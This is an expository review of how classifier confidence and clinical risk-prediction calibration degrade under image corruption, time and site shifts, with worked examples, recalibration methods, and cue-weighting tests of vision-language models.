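An ordinary network's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. Ovadia and colleagues compared this with several methods meant to improve it. Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities after training, and an ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages the probabilities from 128 such runs. Last-layer dropout does this only right before the final layer.

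The table shows the median and upper quartile of ECE across all the corrupted versions of each collection.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | .127 | .288 | .102 | .164 |
| Temperature scaling | .049 | .180 | .072 | .129 |
| Last-layer dropout | .136 | .292 | .071 | .123 |
| Dropout | .034 | .174 | .043 | .109 |
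| Ensemble of ten | .037 | .110 | .032 | .053 |

These figures pool all five strengths, so the upper quartile does not correspond to any one strength. Ovadia and colleagues also measured each strength separately and found that calibration got worse with stronger corruption for every method. Ensembles held up best. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile (.022 against .031), but a much higher one on the versions that were hardest to calibrate.

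Corruption strength is only a rough measure of difficulty. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to match its own corruptions to the standard ones, but found that different types still varied in difficulty at the same strength. An average across types at strength 3 therefore mixes mild and severe damage.

### One temperature for every picture

A network computes a score z_k for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities:

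p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 unless someone changes it. Raising it moves the probabilities closer together, and lowering it moves them apart. Dividing every score by T doesn't change which score is highest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. To choose T, a researcher takes labelled pictures the network did not see in training and finds the value that minimizes the average of −log p for the right labels.

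With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap d between the two scores and the temperature T, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). Suppose that clean pictures with a gap of 4 are classified correctly 88 percent of the time. At T = 1 the network's confidence on them is 98 percent, and T = 2 corrects it to 88 percent. Now suppose that blur shrinks the gap to 3 and lowers accuracy to 65 percent. At T = 2, confidence falls only to 82 percent, 17 points too high. The blurred pictures would need a temperature of about 4.8.

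That higher temperature would be wrong for other kinds of damage. If lightly compressed pictures also have a gap of 3 but are right 82 percent of the time, T = 2 is already right for them. The formula uses only the scores, so at any temperature it gives blurred and compressed pictures with the same gap the same confidence. Fitting T on clean pictures removes the tracking error on those pictures but leaves the shift effect of each corruption.

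A temperature fitted on clean pictures can make calibration worse on corrupted ones, because it can raise confidence that is already too high. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small model that answers questions about images to identify the food in 100 photographs, with four options for each. The model was right on 99 percent of the clean photographs and stated about 90 percent confidence. In severe low light, it was right on 22 percent and stated 87 percent confidence.

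The model was underconfident on the clean photographs, so the best temperature for them was low, at .50. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which raises a confidence of 90 percent to 98.8 percent and reduces the clean ECE from .090 to .002. The same change raises 87 percent to 97.8 percent, and ECE in severe low light rose from .650 to .756. With about 100 photographs per condition, the exact accuracy in severe low light is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 14 to 30 percent), but the model was overconfident across that whole range.

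### Why disagreement helps

An ensemble can lower its confidence on a corrupted picture even if none of its members does. It works in four steps:

1. Train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights.
2. Run all of them on the new picture.
3. Average their probabilities for each class.
4. Choose the class with the highest average, and use that average as the confidence.

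Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from five networks that choose between "cat" and "dog", each 90 percent confident in its own answer. If all five choose "cat", the ensemble's confidence is also 90 percent. If a blurred picture splits them three to two in favour of "cat", the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is (3 × .9 + 2 × .1)/5, or 58 percent.

In general, for M networks,

max_k (1/M)·Σ_m p_m,k ≤ (1/M)·Σ_m max_k p_m,k

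The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is its members' average confidence. The two are equal only when all members share a top class, so disagreement about the top class always puts the ensemble's confidence below that average. This improves calibration under corruption if members disagree more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. They plausibly do, because training pushes every network towards the same answers on clean pictures but not on pictures unlike them.

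Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble benefited only from being larger. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption than the originals. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain. The ensemble did not improve calibration on every kind of data. When Ovadia and colleagues predicted clicks on advertisements and replaced some input categories at random, the ensemble's median ECE was .100, about the same as the ordinary model's .097. Temperature scaling raised the ordinary model's ECE to .113.

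The inequality also implies a trade-off, because averaging networks that are already calibrated on clean pictures tends to make the ensemble underconfident on those pictures. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found this trade-off in a study of 420 models on eight tasks, with natural changes such as new places and new cameras. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave better calibration on the changed images, but fitting one to the finished ensemble gave better calibration on ordinary images in five of the eight tasks.

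Ensemble members also have to differ in more than their final layers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Their ensembles, each made of five final layers on top of one fixed encoder, did not counteract the loss of calibration. All five layers received the same damaged features, so their predictions probably differed little. Last-layer dropout has the same limitation, and on CIFAR-10 it was no better than the ordinary network.

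### When a different mix of pictures breaks calibration

So far, the data used to set confidence has contained no corrupted pictures. Confidence can also be wrong when the data includes them, if their share later changes. Suppose that, among pictures with a score of .8, the model is right on 90 percent of the sharp ones and 70 percent of the blurred ones. If half of these pictures are blurred, 80 percent of the answers are right, which matches the score. If all of them are blurred, only 70 percent are right, so the score is ten points too high.

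This is covariate shift, since the mix of sharp and blurred pictures has changed but each kind is as difficult as before. The network's score was right only for the average of the two kinds in the old mix. A network that gave sharp pictures .9 and blurred ones .7 would stay calibrated under any mix.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state exactly when calibration survives such a change. Let P(y | x) be the true probability of label y for input x, which covariate shift leaves alone, and let s be the network's score. What a score means stays the same if and only if

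E_training[P(y | x) | s] = E_deployment[P(y | x) | s] for every score s

The inputs that receive a given score must have the same average chance of having label y before and after the change. This is because the share of cases with label y at a given score is the average of P(y | x) over the inputs with that score. In the blurred-picture example, that average drops from 80 to 70 percent, so the condition fails.

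Under this condition, a model's calibration stays the same when the data change, even if it was poor to begin with. In an example by Dong and colleagues, the inputs −1 and 1 both receive a score of .75, although the true probability for each is .5. When the data shift from mostly negative to mostly positive numbers, the score remains 25 percentage points too high.

The older remedy is to reweight the training data until its mix matches deployment. Each example counts in proportion to

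w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_training(x)

If half the labelled pictures were blurred and all the new ones are, sharp pictures get a weight of 0 and blurred ones a weight of 2. Recalibrating with these weights correctly lowers the score of .8 to .7. But if only 1 percent of 1,000 labelled pictures were blurred, each of those ten gets a weight of 100, and one extra mistake among them lowers the estimated accuracy by 10 points. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 14 points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 blurred pictures. If none of the labelled pictures were blurred, as in the corruption tests, the weight would be infinite.

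The expectation condition is weaker. Suppose deployment replaces every blurred picture with an underexposed one, and the model is also right on 70 percent of the underexposed pictures it scores at .8. The weights are infinite because underexposed pictures are new, but a score of .8 corresponds to the same accuracy as before.

Dong and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty that a network minimizes during training, using unlabelled pictures from deployment. They tested it on changes in the style of handwritten and printed digits. Errors were largest on photographs of house numbers, where the penalty reduced a small network's ECE from 61.9 to 21.5 percent. The ECE was 63.7 percent with a reweighting method and 23.7 percent with a method designed for worst-case shifts. Calibration with labels from the house numbers reduced it to 1.0 percent, so the penalty achieved most of the possible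 improvement but left a large error. One likely reason is that the penalty needs an estimate of P(y | x) for the new pictures, and the layer that supplies this estimate learns only from labelled old ones.

### Keeping the uncertainty of early training

Temperature scaling and ensembles correct overconfidence after networks have been trained. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent it. Standard training pushes the probability of the right label towards 100 percent for every training picture, even ambiguous ones. Xie and colleagues observed that ECE on new pictures reaches its minimum early in training and then rises, while accuracy improves only a little.

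Their method, early-uncertainty-anchored calibration, first trains a network normally and saves a copy from the point where it is best calibrated. On CIFAR-10 this is after 60 of 200 passes through the data. The saved copy supplies two sets of probabilities for each training picture. One set, p_early, is its ordinary output. The other, q, depends on how closely the picture's features resemble the typical features of each class. The final network then minimizes

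ordinary loss + α·KL(p_early ‖ p) + β·KL(q ‖ p)

where p is its current output and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Pictures that looked ambiguous early on therefore keep a lower confidence, whereas a temperature treats all pictures alike.

On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the method reduced ECE from .034 to .005 without lowering accuracy. Using a late copy as the anchor reduced it only to .021, so the timing matters. On corrupted pictures, the method had a lower ECE than most of the compared methods at every corruption strength. That comparison included neither temperature scaling nor ensembles, so it doesn't show whether the method beats the best result of 2019. Part of the advantage may also come from its lower ECE on clean pictures. In a test with text, a language model fine-tuned on easy science questions had an ECE of .254 on common-sense questions, and the method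 reduced this to .125.

Researchers can also change which cues a network relies on. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters fine detail out of training images, on the grounds that shifts mostly alter fine patterns and leave shapes intact. This cut calibration error on a collection of tissue slides by 40 percent.

### Large pretrained models

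Some newer image networks seem to contradict the 2019 results, because their calibration improves as images become more corrupted. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three such networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on 19 corruptions of ImageNet. As the corruption got stronger, expected calibration error (ECE) rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones.

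The newer networks start out underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of the clean pictures correctly but had an expected calibration error of .094, more than twice that of an older network with 81.8 percent accuracy. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so at first it brings the two closer together and partly cancels the initial underconfidence.

Temperature scaling removes this safety margin. On clean pictures, it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from .094 to .016. At the two highest corruption strengths, however, it made EVA's ECE .018 and .034 higher than with no correction. The same problem occurred with the food photographs in the dark.

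Hekler and colleagues also found that confidence drifted upwards relative to accuracy much less in the newer networks, so cancellation is only part of the explanation. They attribute this smaller drift to extensive pretraining on similar images. But one of the older networks had also been pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so such pretraining cannot be enough on its own. When the researchers adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose with corruption for all of them, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

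Roschewitz and colleagues found stronger evidence that pretraining improves calibration. Across their eight tasks, networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated on changed images than networks trained from scratch, and a separate check indicated that model size did not explain the difference.

Pretraining on the right subject does not guarantee this benefit. Lehmann and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images were as accurate and as well calibrated on clean images as encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. On two datasets where all the encoders received the same colour channels, ECE was .023 for the satellite encoders and .024 for the others. Under moderate cloud, it rose to .44 for the satellite encoders and .25 for the others.

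When cloud or noise covered the image, the satellite encoders' features changed less than those of the other encoders. They averaged .82 on a scale where 1 means an unchanged arrangement of features, while the others averaged .61. However, the satellite encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task, and their confidence hardly changed. About 14 percent of their answers were wrong, highly confident and based on heavily altered features, compared with 6 percent for the others. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational.

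If confidence doesn't change when a photograph is damaged, users can't rely on it to decide which answers to check. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15 percent, yet almost no answers had low enough confidence to be set aside. Less extreme damage can leave discrimination, the ability to separate classes, intact. *CRS-Bench* (2026) reports medical image models that still separated the classes well under corruption while their calibration error (ECE) rose by about .1. Across 43 combinations of model, data and corruption, the loss of discrimination and the loss of calibration correlated at only .63.

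Ferdous found that the food model's output probabilities predicted its errors much better than its stated confidence did. The AUC for the output probabilities was .92 on clean photographs but fell to .62 in severe low light, which was not reliably better than chance. Ferdous therefore recommends checking a photograph's quality before giving it to the model. Brightness can still be measured when darkness has destroyed the features the model uses.

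## Hospital prediction models after a change of time or place

Hospital data change without anyone intending it. Many hospitals use models that take a patient's electronic record and estimate the risk of a complication, such as kidney injury or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The cues include age, laboratory results, which tests doctors ordered and which drugs they prescribed. The last two depend on the habits of the staff, and a new guideline or scanner can change what they predict.

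These models predict a patient's risk of an outcome. A predicted 8 percent risk of kidney injury is equivalent to 92 percent confidence that there will be none, so a model that predicts too high a risk is underconfident in that answer. This section uses the simpler term overprediction for the mean predicted risk minus the share of patients who have the outcome. Overprediction splits into a tracking error and a shift effect, as overconfidence does.

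### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tested how long such models stay accurate. They trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict kidney injury that begins during the stay, then applied the unchanged models to admissions from each of the next nine years. The models included logistic regression, which adds up weighted cues and converts the sum to a probability; random forests, which average many decision trees; and neural networks.

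*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that discrimination stayed stable in seven models of kidney injury, with an AUC of roughly .75, but that all seven came to overpredict. The overprediction grew over the years in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent.

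### A score that becomes too high

A small example with these two rates shows how calibration can fail while discrimination stays the same. Suppose a model has one cue, a warning sign in a blood test, which appears in 60 percent of the patients who will develop kidney injury and in 20 percent of the others. In the first year, 77 of 1,000 patients develop kidney injury. About 46 of them have the sign, as do about 185 of the other 923, so the risk for a patient with the sign is 46/231, or 20 percent. In the later year, only 62 of 1,000 patients develop kidney injury, but the sign is as common as before in each group.

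| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney injury | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| True risk with the sign | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| True risk without the sign | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Model's mean predicted risk | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Overprediction | 0 | 1.4 points |
| AUC | .70 | .70 |

The model still gives risks of 20 and 4 percent, and both are now too high. Its tracking error is zero, so all 1.4 points are a shift effect. The AUC can't change, because it depends only on how common the sign is among patients with and without kidney injury. If doctors give a protective treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 18 percent, they will treat every patient with the sign, although none of them has an actual risk that high.

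This is label shift. The rate can also fall because healthier patients come to the hospital, which is covariate shift. If the share of patients with the sign dropped from 23 to about 14 percent while the risks stayed at 20 and 4 percent, the rate would again be 6.2 percent. The predicted risks would still be correct, but the AUC would fall to .66 because patients would differ less from one another. If the hospital lowered all its scores because the rate had fallen, a well-calibrated model would begin to underestimate risk.

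Real data show this loss of discrimination too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models, whose median AUC fell from .76 on their original data to .64 on clinical trial data. Adjusting for the differences in patients raised it to .68, so about a third of the loss occurred because trial patients resemble one another.

### Rates, patients and associations

Davis and colleagues compared the drift with changes in the outcome rate, the mix of patients and the association between predictors and outcome. Growing overprediction was strongly linked to the falling rate of kidney injury. The changes in association, known as concept shift, coincided with the years in which the models' drift diverged. This makes sense because a model that relies heavily on a weakening cue should drift more than one that relies on it little.

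Changes in patient mix had a clearer effect on a parallel set of models that predicted death within 30 days of admission. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that the random forest, the neural network and a form of logistic regression that penalizes large weights were less susceptible to these changes than the other models. The penalized regression drifted about as little as the random forest.

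This evidence is all correlational, and several things changed at once. The veterans became older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. A model that was right for each kind of patient should not overpredict just because the patients became healthier. It seems more likely that the risk for a given patient fell, perhaps because care or record-keeping changed.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk in Great Britain and Ireland because its predictions rose while the death rate fell. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average risk of 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6 percent, and 2.8 percent died. Overprediction therefore grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, with higher predictions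 accounting for 2 points of the increase and the lower death rate for 1.3. Surgeons may have accepted riskier patients because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. The AUC stayed between .79 and .85, with no systematic decline.

Neither regressions nor machine-learning models such as random forests and neural networks are reliably immune to drift, so the kidney-injury results alone don't justify replacing one with the other. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later periods while tree-based models gave risks that were somewhat too extreme.

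### Recognizing the hospital from an X-ray

A model's cues can change as much between hospitals as over a decade. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested them on X-rays from Indiana University's network, which supplied no training data. The three sources provided 158,323 images in total. Labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images, but only 1.2 percent of NIH's and 1.0 percent of Indiana's.

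Because the rates differ so much, the hospital is a useful cue, and a network trained on both hospitals makes better predictions if it can tell where an X-ray comes from. Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the image are .342/.658, and multiplying them by four gives a probability of 68 percent. At NIH, the probability for the same patch would be only 5 percent.

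Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The network didn't need the token, though, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

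The AUC of the pneumonia detectors depended on where Zech and colleagues tested them:

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | .750 | .695 | .773 | .725 |
| Mount Sinai | .717 | .802 | .862 | .756 |
| Both | .733 | .805 | .931 | .815 |

The detector trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of .931 on the pooled images but did much worse on each hospital separately. About 91 percent of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 percent of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of (1 + .91 − .20)/2, or about .86. Zech and colleagues measured .861 for this rule on their test images, but the rule cannot detect pneumonia within a single hospital, because it ranks all of that hospital's images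 equally.

The AUC of the detector trained on pooled data fell from .931 to .815 in Indiana, but it was still the highest of the three there, so the drop does not mean that pooling harmed the detector. The .931 figure was a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere.

Zech and colleagues then varied the disease rates at the two hospitals. Each set of patients they drew had 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was .739 on new images from those hospitals and .732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and .1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to .899 on new images from the two hospitals but was .641 on the Indiana images. This suggests that relying on the hospital cue made the detector worse at recognizing the disease. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because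 only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, and the 95 percent intervals for .732 and .641 overlap.

Most of these results concern discrimination, but Zech and colleagues also measured calibration in supplementary plots, where the ideal slope is 1. The slope was .047 when they applied the Mount Sinai detector to NIH data and 10.4 when they applied the NIH detector to Mount Sinai data. The AUCs for these transfers were .717 and .695, a loss of 6 to 9 points, while the predicted risks were almost meaningless as probabilities.

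Some of the gap in disease rates came from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as possible, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were also too ill to travel to the X-ray department, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients.

Such cues also exist within a single hospital. Another network identified without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, against 32.8 percent in the emergency department). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images.

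Such cues can account for nearly all of a model's apparent skill. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of .78. The AUC fell to .67 when evaluators compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to .52, hardly better than chance, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order.

### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors' own decisions can also serve as cues, as in a sepsis warning model that Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems, supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was .63, while Epic had reported .76 to .83. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases,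 and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. The model was also poorly calibrated.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training can help with differences between hospitals, but it doesn't address another weakness. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported that the original model, tested at Michigan, had an AUC of .62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was close to chance when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

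An order for a blood culture is a strong sign of sepsis because it means a doctor already suspects it. The cue is valid in a test that covers the whole hospital stay, but it is missing when a warning would be useful. A cue's validity should therefore be measured over the moments when someone will use the prediction.

A sudden change in patients also affected sepsis alerts. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

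### Updating the intercept, the slope or the whole model

Hospitals can often repair a model's risks without building a new one. The usual method works with log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits

logit(p_new) = a + b·logit(p_old)

to recent patients with known outcomes.

The smallest update keeps b at 1 and changes only the intercept a, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. This is the right correction for the blood test example, where the overall odds of kidney injury fell from .077/.923 to .062/.938, a factor of .79, so a = ln(.79), or −.23. The scores of 20 percent and 4 percent become 16.5 percent and 3.2 percent. The same update works if better care has lowered every patient's odds by the same proportion.

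Changing the slope b as well corrects risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100 percent for patients whose true risk is 75 percent, and near zero for those whose true risk is 25 percent. Such a model has a calibration slope below 1. A slope of .5 takes the square root of the odds, so a predicted risk of 90 percent becomes 75 percent and one of 10 percent becomes 25 percent. This can correct the predictions when all the cues have weakened by about the same proportion. Machine learning researchers call the two-parameter update Platt scaling, and *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used it for models of sepsis and delirium because it suits small data sets.

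Neither update can correct for a single cue whose relation to risk has changed. Suppose a model predicts a 20 percent risk for two groups of equal size. One group has poor kidney function, and its true risk is still 20 percent. The other takes a drug that doctors used to reserve for the sickest patients but now prescribe routinely, and its true risk has fallen to 8 percent. An update based only on the score must assign both groups the same risk. The best single value is 14 percent, which is right on average but 6 points too low for the first group and 6 points too high for the second. Only refitting the weights of the individual cues can separate the groups.

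Sometimes it is better to fix the records than the model. *Against reflexive recalibration* discusses a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in ordinary clinics. Its training data came from a screening trial in which staff had to record family history for every participant. In ordinary clinics, staff may record a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive, so an entry there probably indicates a higher risk than the model assumes.

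The table lists which update suits each kind of change.

| What has changed | Effect on the old scores | Suitable update |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate, with cues as common as before in each outcome group (label shift) | All odds wrong by the same factor | Intercept |
| Strength of all cues, in the same proportion (concept shift) | Risks too extreme or too modest | Intercept and slope |
| Meaning of one cue (concept shift) | Different errors for patients with the same score | Refit |
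| Patient mix only (covariate shift) | None, if each kind of patient had the right risk | None |

Real models rarely meet the condition in the last row fully, so a new mix of patients can still make their scores less reliable, as in the example of sharp and blurred photographs.

In practice, several things usually change at once. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated a new population that differed in patient mix, outcome rate and the strength of a predictor. When only the intercept was updated, the median calibration slope was still only about .75. When both the intercept and slope were updated, it was .95 or higher, though the slope varied a good deal between simulations. A model fitted only to the new population's data had the lowest AUC and a slope of .73, so refitting is not necessarily the safest choice. *A Transfer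 Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* gives the usual reason, that new data are often scarce and a refitted model may overfit them.

A correction made for one place may also be wrong for another. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 deaths occurred for every 100 predicted, and the calibration slope was .50. For a new group of patients, the plausible range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. Lowering the model's intercept to correct the average overprediction would increase the error wherever the model already predicted too few deaths.

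### When a model changes its own cues

A successful model can also make the data later used to retrain it misleading. Suppose that 100 patients show a certain sign and 40 of them would die without treatment. The model flags them, doctors treat them, and only 20 die. The hospital's records now link the sign with a risk of 20 percent. If the hospital refits the model to these records, and doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30 percent, they will stop treating this group and deaths will return to 40 in 100. The refitted model is calibrated for treated patients, but doctors need to know the risk without treatment.

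ACP Internist describes a simulation that used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions to estimate how large this effect could be. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* gives the figures. When the researchers retrained a model that predicts death once after its introduction, and kept it sensitive enough to catch 90 percent of deaths, its specificity (the share of survivors it doesn't flag) fell by 9 to 39 percent. Models can also interfere with one another. A model for predicting death built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity.

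Refitting is the standard remedy when a cue's meaning has changed, but here the treatment prompted by the model caused the change. To account for this, a hospital would have to record which patients it treated because of an alert, and even then it could not observe what would have happened to them without the treatment.

### Monitoring models in use

More recent studies found the same pattern as in the veterans' hospitals. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration deteriorated earlier and further than discrimination, with AUC remaining acceptable for long periods. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model kept an AUC of nearly .90 at a new site, but its calibration slope was .304, and only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 predicted.

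The causes may differ from those found in 2017. *Validation is not enough* found that deterioration was linked more strongly to missing inputs, late data and changes in the available features than to the patients' demographics or the outcome rate. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong link with the outcome rate. Davis and colleagues ran their models on past records, which might explain some of the difference, since results can also arrive late or not at all when a model is in daily use. Neither study shows by experiment what caused the drift.

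The Care Assessment Needs score, a tool that the veterans' health system uses nationally, has drifted. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined patients whose risk was above the 90th percentile and found that correctly flagged patients fell from 1.8 to 1.4 percent of everyone scored. If the score flagged a tenth of patients throughout, the share of flags that were correct fell from about 18 to 14 percent. That drop alone doesn't show whether the score ranked patients less well or the outcome became rarer.

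In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether models that predict death in intensive care become less certain about unfamiliar patients. They left groups such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy out of the training data. The models' certainty did not distinguish these groups from familiar patients, except for newborns, who differed most from the rest. When the researchers multiplied a single measurement by up to 10,000, as a faulty device might, most models, including ordinary ensembles, became more certain. In a logistic regression, this happens because an enormous value multiplied by its weight pushes the predicted risk towards 0 or 100 percent.

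Hospitals therefore have to compare predictions with outcomes, and that takes time. Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance drops quickly, instead of only at fixed intervals of six months or a year. But Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that require at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome to judge a model properly. At a kidney-injury rate of 6.2 percent, that is about 1,600 to 3,200 admissions, which would take a hospital with 500 admissions a month three to seven months to collect.

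## Images against text: do models weight cues by their reliability?

Hospitals may need months of outcomes to find out that a cue has stopped working, but some losses of reliability are visible at once. For example, a model given a blurred photograph and a written description could rely more on the description. To test whether models do this, researchers have borrowed a method that psychologists use to study how people combine sight, hearing and touch.

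### The cue-conflict method

The method measures how much each cue influences an answer (its utilization, in the terms of the lens model) and compares that with how much it should. It has four steps:

1. Give the judge each cue alone, many times, and measure the variance of its errors.
2. Present both cues together with slightly different values.
3. Read the weights from the answer. If an image puts a marker at .60 on a line and a text puts it at .50, an answer of .58 gives the image a weight of .8 and the text a weight of .2.
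4. Compare these weights with the ideal ones.

The disagreement between the cues has to be large enough to measure. But if it is too obvious, people may stop combining them, according to *Learning new perceptual skills*, a study of depth perception.

If the errors of the two cues are independent and neither cue is biased, the most accurate average weights each cue by the inverse of its error variance:

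w_image = (1/σ²_image) / (1/σ²_image + 1/σ²_text)

Suppose the judge's error has a standard deviation of .05 with the image alone and .10 with the text alone. The inverse variances are 400 and 100, so the image should get a weight of .8. The combined answer then has an error of .045, smaller than with either cue alone. If blur raises the image's error to .20, its inverse variance drops to 25 and its ideal weight to .2, which gives a combined error of .089. A judge that kept the old weights would have an error of .161, larger than the .10 it would have if it ignored the image.

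### Noise, past validity and confidence

A cue can be unreliable because it is noisy at the moment or because it has low validity, meaning that it has often been wrong. A smudged thermometer is noisy, and anyone trying to read it will notice. If a clean thermometer has often been several degrees off, only someone who has compared its readings with the real temperature will know to discount it. Both problems make errors larger, so the ideal weights should reflect both. *Trust in haptic assistance*, a study of people who located a target by sight and touch, therefore calculates ideal weights from errors across many trials, not just from the uncertainty within one.

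A judge can weight its cues correctly and still be overconfident. If errors follow a normal distribution, the marker falls within .074 of the ideal answer 90 percent of the time when the image is clear. If a judge adjusts its weights perfectly to the blur but still gives that range with 90 percent confidence, the range will contain the marker only 59 percent of the time. A judge that keeps the old weights can still be calibrated if it widens the range to .27 on either side of its answer.

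### A marker on a line

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) applied the method to six open vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Each image showed a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, at one of six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the marker's position at one of six levels of precision, either exactly or as a range such as "between .4 and .6". On conflict trials, the sentence was based on a position .05 or .10 away from the marker, and its range was not always centred on that position. Each model answered 250 questions for each of the 36 combinations of image quality and sentence precision.

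Xie and Alanwar compared the observed weights with two ideals. The first is the inverse-variance rule. The second treats all positions inside a range as equally likely and rules out the rest. Under this second ideal, if a clear image shows the marker at .57, the best answer is close to .57 rather than a compromise with the range's midpoint of .50.

The slopes in the table show how much the image's observed weight rises when its ideal weight rises. A slope of 1 means the observed weight rises as much as the ideal weight, and a slope of 0 means it does not change with the ideal weight.

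| Model | Slope, inverse-variance ideal | Slope, range ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | .99 | .82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | .99 | .69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | .64 | .43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | .61 | .35 |
| Idefics3-8B | .30 | .25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | .23 | .11 |

All six models therefore responded to current noise in the right direction, but more weakly than the more appropriate ideal would. The two weakest models were also the worst at reading the ruler.

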